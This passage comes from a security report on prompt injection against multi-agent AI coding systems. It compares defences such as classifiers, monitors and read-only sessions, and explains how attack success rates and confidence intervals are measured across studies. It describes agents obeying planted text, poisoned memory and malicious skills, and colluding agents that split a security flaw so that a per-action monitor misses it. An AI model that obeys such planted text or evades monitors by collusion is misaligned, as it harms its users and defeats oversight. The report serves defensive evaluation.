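The evidence on prompt injection is less informative about the classifier. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the extra safeguards, so there were almost no successful attacks left for the classifier to stop. Apollo Research tested the classifier harder by inserting attacks into real coding sessions. It missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

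Auto mode still relies on a model's judgement rather than a fixed limit. In part, it checks whether an action matches what the user wanted, and Jha and colleagues bypassed that kind of check in other systems. Anthropic recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

An approval can also cover more agents than the user expects. When a background sub-agent in Claude Code asks for permission and the user grants it for the rest of the session, the grant applies to every agent in the session, including the orchestrator. A user who wants to help one reviewing sub-agent finish its job could therefore widen every agent's access. The single-use approvals in *Bounded Agents* avoid this.

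### Whether fixed limits make agents too rigid

The main objection to all these limits is that people use orchestrators for work whose steps they can't list in advance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. A reviewing agent might find that it has to build a project to understand it, and a fixed rule would block the build. In Muruaga's tests, limits did prevent agents from completing some tasks.

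One response is to apply a permission change automatically if it narrows what an agent can do and ask for approval if it widens it, as Progent now does. People may again approve requests by habit, but they have far fewer to read. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of permission prompts, so they evidently pay attention to some decisions. They may reject many of those plans for being poor rather than unsafe.

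How much these limits get in the way also depends on the job. Reviewing an unfamiliar repository mostly requires reading, so strict limits interfere little with the work where the text is least trustworthy. Developers working on their own code need more freedom and encounter less hostile text. They can use a read-only session for the review and a separate one with normal permissions for later work. The second session shouldn't automatically load notes from the first, because those notes may contain the planted text, and a gateway like Muruaga's would no longer have a record of what the first session had read.

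## How attack success is measured and compared

A developer choosing between these defences can't simply compare published attack success rates to see how much each one reduces the risk. The rate is the number of successful trials divided by the total, but researchers decide for themselves what counts as a success and what counts as a trial. Of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited, 13 calculated a rate from their own experiments. They counted different events, so 60% in one can't be compared with 60% in another.

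### What the percentage counts

In an invented example, a team of agents reviews a hostile repository 100 times. A sub-agent opens the hostile file in 80 reviews and repeats its claims to the orchestrator in 60. The orchestrator makes the tool call the attacker wanted in 30, and the damage is completed in 12. The attack success rate is then 60%, 30% or 12%, depending on which of the last three outcomes counts as success. If researchers count completed damage only among the 80 reviews in which the sub-agent opened the file, the rate is 15%.

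Studies differ in when they count an attack as successful. In one *AutoRedClaw* test, the attack succeeds when the agent installs a malicious skill, although the user's logins would not be stolen until a later session. Triedman and colleagues counted a success only when the multi-agent system was about to run the attacker's script. They tried classifying the logs with GPT-4o-mini, but it missed far too many attacks, so they relied on text searches and manual checks.

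The final answer is a poor measure of harm. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, two sub-agents deleted a file in a run that a test scoring only the final answer would have recorded as safe.

The success rate also depends on where the attacker starts. An experiment that begins with a compromised sub-agent skips the step of compromising it, where many attacks fail. The rate also rises with extra attempts and falls with added safeguards, as it did in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6.

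A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent works poorly. Triedman and colleagues asked their agent teams to read harmless pages, and those using Gemini models succeeded in 86% of trials. This success rate is a rough ceiling for attacks that depend on reading a page. Magentic-One with Gemini 1.5 Pro ran the attacker's script slightly more often than it read a harmless page, so it had already reached the ceiling.

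### What a sound test needs

To find out whether using a team makes a hostile repository more dangerous, a tester needs four measurements. Let T₁ be the share of team runs that end in harm when the repository contains the hostile text, and T₀ the share when it doesn't. Let S₁ and S₀ be the same shares for a single agent with the same tools. The extra effect of the team is

(T₁ − T₀) − (S₁ − S₀).

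The clean runs, T₀ and S₀, matter because agents can cause harm even without an attacker. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included 55 ambiguous or risky tasks with no hostile content. Across 12 models, 20% to 62% of these tasks ended in an unsafe outcome.

If the team includes a weaker model, the tester also needs a team in which every agent runs on the same model. Otherwise the tester can't tell whether a bad result came from delegation or from the weaker model. Wang and Mannby ran all these controls in their forged-file experiments, so their results are easier to interpret than most.

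One run per task isn't enough, as the 13% disagreement between Wang and Mannby's repeated measurements shows. A tester who runs two arrangements on the same tasks should also compare the results task by task, so that a few unusually easy tasks can't favour one arrangement.

Tests should let the attacker respond to failure. In *AgentCanary*, an AI attacker revised 46 direct requests after seeing how the target reacted. Unsafe outcomes rose from 21.7% to 39.1% for GPT-5.4 and from 23.9% to 50.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but fell from 28.3% to 19.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. That fall is a difference of four tasks, and it is weak evidence of how Claude would fare against a determined attacker, who would keep the original wording if the revision worked less well.

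The tester should inspect the files, accounts, messages and saved memory after each run, and record separately whether the agents finished the user's task.

### ORBIT

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) presents software, released in September, for running this kind of controlled comparison on teams of agents. The software extends Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework. The researcher specifies the agents and their connections, the tasks, the attack, the defence, the order in which agents act and the scoring, and can change one of these while holding the others fixed to see its effect. The tasks cover coding, web browsing, desktop use, customer service and the division of shared resources.

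An LLM judge gives each agent i a score Cᵢ of 0 if it refused the attack, 0.5 if it planned harmful steps without taking them, and 1 if it carried them out. For a team of n agents, ORBIT then calculates

propagation depth = (C₁ + … + Cₙ)/n,

and records a successful attack if any agent scored 1. If all four agents in a team plan harm and none acts, the depth is 0.5 and the attack fails. If one acts and the other three refuse, the depth is only 0.25 but the attack succeeds. A rate alone would hide how far the first attack spread.

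The main experiment used teams fixing several bugs in shared code. In one version, the researchers instructed a single agent to slip in a security flaw. In the other, two agents each contributed part of a flaw. Each cell in the table shows attack success over 50 runs.

| Defence | One compromised agent | Two colluding agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72% | 30% |
| Security instructions in the system prompt | 64% | 40% |
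| Monitor that judges each action | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian agent that also sees the history | 12% | 34% |
| Separate model that reads tool output | 48% | 24% |

The monitor reduced attack success by 60 percentage points when one agent was compromised but did not reduce it when two colluded, probably because each colluding agent's actions looked harmless on their own. The experiment had only 50 runs, so it could have missed a modest benefit against collusion. A company that tested its monitor only on single compromised agents would still badly overestimate its protection against colluding ones.

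The monitor also wrongly blocked something in 28% of ordinary tasks, but the agents usually recovered by trying again. Raising its threshold removed these false alarms but increased attack success from 12% back to 30%. The separate reading model hurt performance more consistently, reducing the share of bugs fixed by 9.2 percentage points.

The judge agreed with a human on 91% of a 100-run sample, so small differences deserve caution. ORBIT also used fixed attacks, which, according to the paper, probably make the defences look stronger than they are. More importantly for the repository review, ORBIT supports indirect prompt injection, but the published experiments cover only harmful user requests, compromised agents and collusion. They don't measure how often a hostile file compromises an agent.

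### AgentDojo and AgentCanary

AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) is the earlier standard benchmark for prompt injection. It gives one agent simulated tasks and inserts hostile instructions into its tool results. That agent reads the hostile text, knows what the user asked for, and chooses the next action. In a multi-agent system, three different agents may do these jobs, so a good AgentDojo score doesn't show what happens when one of them passes on a misleading report.

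No fixed correction converts a single-agent score into a team score. In ORBIT's tests, Qwen3-235B completed 17% of harmful browser tasks alone and 36% under an orchestrator. In Malla and Siby's comparisons, team scores were higher than single-agent scores in some cases and lower in others, depending on the model and the attack.

*AgentCanary*, released in June, also tests single agents, but under more realistic conditions than AgentDojo. Its 496 tasks run in isolated containers with working tools, prepared inboxes, web pages and simulated bank accounts. The software records changed files, new processes and network connections, so the judge doesn't have to rely on the agent's report of what it did. Tasks can continue across sessions, which lets a poisoned memory cause harm later.

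The judge scores three things: whether harm occurred, whether the agent recognised the danger, and whether it finished the legitimate task. The scores can differ widely. When hostile instructions appeared among ordinary task material, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored at least 95 out of 100 for preventing harm but no more than 23 for recognising the attack. It may have ignored the instructions without understanding that they were hostile, so there is less reason to expect the same result against a different attack.

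For most tasks, the overall score gives 60% of the weight to preventing harm and 20% to each of the other two scores. An agent that prevents all harm but notices nothing and does no useful work therefore gets 60, while one that gets half marks for preventing harm and full marks on the rest gets 70. The separate scores are more useful to a buyer concerned about security.

Averaged over the 12 models, unsafe outcomes occurred in 9% of tests with indirect injection, 42% with poisoned memory and 62% with skills whose harmful part was hidden in a script. The 9% is an average over three attack templates. The most effective succeeded about 17.5% of the time, and a real attacker would have no reason to use the other two.

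The harness also affected scores, but the effect depended on the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 59.0 on OpenClaw and 43.8 on Hermes, while GLM-5 did better on Hermes. The average across eight models doesn't show these differences, because it was between 50 and 52 points on each of the three harnesses.

In AgentCanary, Claude Opus 4.6 came first overall with 83.9 points, 14 ahead of the next model, but it was also the judge. AgentCanary chose it for that role after a small pilot in which its judgements were the most stable and the closest to human ones. Its lead is probably too large for favouritism to explain all of it, but AgentCanary should have checked the ranking with a judge from another company.

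### How much a set of trials can show

Even with a clear definition of success, a measured rate is only an estimate. In Triedman and colleagues' web test, Magentic-One with GPT-4o ran the attacker's script in 35 of 60 trials, or 58%. The Wilson method, which ORBIT's researchers also use, gives a 95% interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the measured rate, n the number of trials and z is 1.96. With p = 35/60 and n = 60, the interval runs from about 46% to 70%.

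That calculation treats the 60 trials as independent, but they came from only six combinations of user request and attack template, and runs of the same combination probably tend to have the same outcome. The interval is therefore a better guide to repeats of those six combinations than to new attacks.

Zero successes in testing don't prove that an attack's true success rate is zero. Clopper–Pearson, a common exact method, gives an upper limit above which n failures in a row would be very unlikely. For a 95% interval, this limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 2% after 180 trials without a success and about 52% after five.

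*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues, October 2026) reports groups of five trials on agents in a system based on A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. One request for a secret failed in all five trials, but succeeded in three of five when the researchers repeated it up to 15 times. Repetition may well have helped, but if it made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in six.

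In the same study, a request that falsely described a sensitive file as harmless succeeded in five of five trials. The control, a plain request for the same file, succeeded in two of five, so the false description doesn't account for the full 100% success rate.

Even a small chance of harm per exposure to hostile text adds up with repeated use. If each exposure has a 1% chance of causing harm, and exposures are independent, the chance of at least one harmful result in 100 exposures is about 63%. If the true rate were 2%, which 180 trials without a successful attack can't rule out, that chance would be 87%. To be reasonably sure that 100 exposures carry less than a 5% risk of harm, a tester would need about 7,200 trials without a successful attack.

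Whether repeated attempts are independent makes a large difference to a user's risk. Suppose the same attack always works on 1% of installations and never on the rest. The average success rate is still 1%, but a randomly chosen user's risk stays at 1% even after 100 reads of the file. Real cases probably fall between this extreme and full independence, since the same model and settings tend to fail on the same text.

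### The main studies side by side

The table gives one result from each study. "No" under spawning means that the researchers chose the agents in advance or tested only one.

| Study | System | Models | Sub-agents spawned? | Entry point | What counts as success | Trials | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triedman and colleagues | AutoGen, Magentic-One | GPT-4o | No | Web page | Team is about to run the attacker's code | 60 | 58% |
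| Naik and colleagues | Database and email team | GPT-4.1-mini | No | Public database table | Private numbers reach the attacker | 3,000 across all conditions | Once per 4–6 questions if the attacker knows the layout |
| Malla and Siby | CrewAI, seven agents | GPT-5.4 | No | Fake login page | Attacker gets the saved password | 36 | 69% |
| *AutoRedClaw* | Codex | GPT-5.4 | No | Poisoned instruction file | Agent carries out the planted instruction | 30 | 63% |
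| Cai and colleagues | OpenClaw | Models from five companies | Yes | Instruction placed in the parent's memory | Child acts on what it inherited | Not reported | Reproduced with all five |
| Wang and Mannby | Claude Code | Opus 5 directing Haiku 4.5 | Yes | Forged records | Correct answer changes to the attacker's | 180 | 42% |
| *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* | OpenCode | GPT-5.6 Sol as orchestrator | No | Sub-agent with a risky goal | Orchestrator acts on its response despite contradiction | Not reported for this model | 48.6% |
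| ORBIT | Coding team, no defence | GPT-5.4 | No | Compromised agent | An agent takes harmful action | 50 | 72% |
| AgentCanary | OpenClaw, single agent | 12 models | No | Emails, pages and files | Judge finds substantial harm | 181 tasks in three versions per model | 9% on average |
| Qiao and colleagues | A2A team | Llama 3 8B | No | User's request | Agent reveals a secret | 5 | 0%, or 60% with repeats |

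Averaging the last column would be meaningless because the rows count different things. Triedman and colleagues' 58% includes the chance that the team reads the page and accepts its claims. ORBIT's 72% covers only what happens after an agent has turned hostile. Naik and colleagues count user questions, while Wang and Mannby count facts. Weighting the rows by number of trials would only give the largest studies the most influence.

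The studies also differ in which attacks and models they tested. *AutoRedClaw* kept attacks that had already worked in its first round, *AgentCanary* averaged across strong and weak templates, and the models range from an early Llama to Opus 5. Comparisons within a study are much more reliable. For example, Wang and Mannby kept the facts and the definition of failure the same when they compared Opus 5 reading the forged files itself with Opus 5 relying on Haiku.
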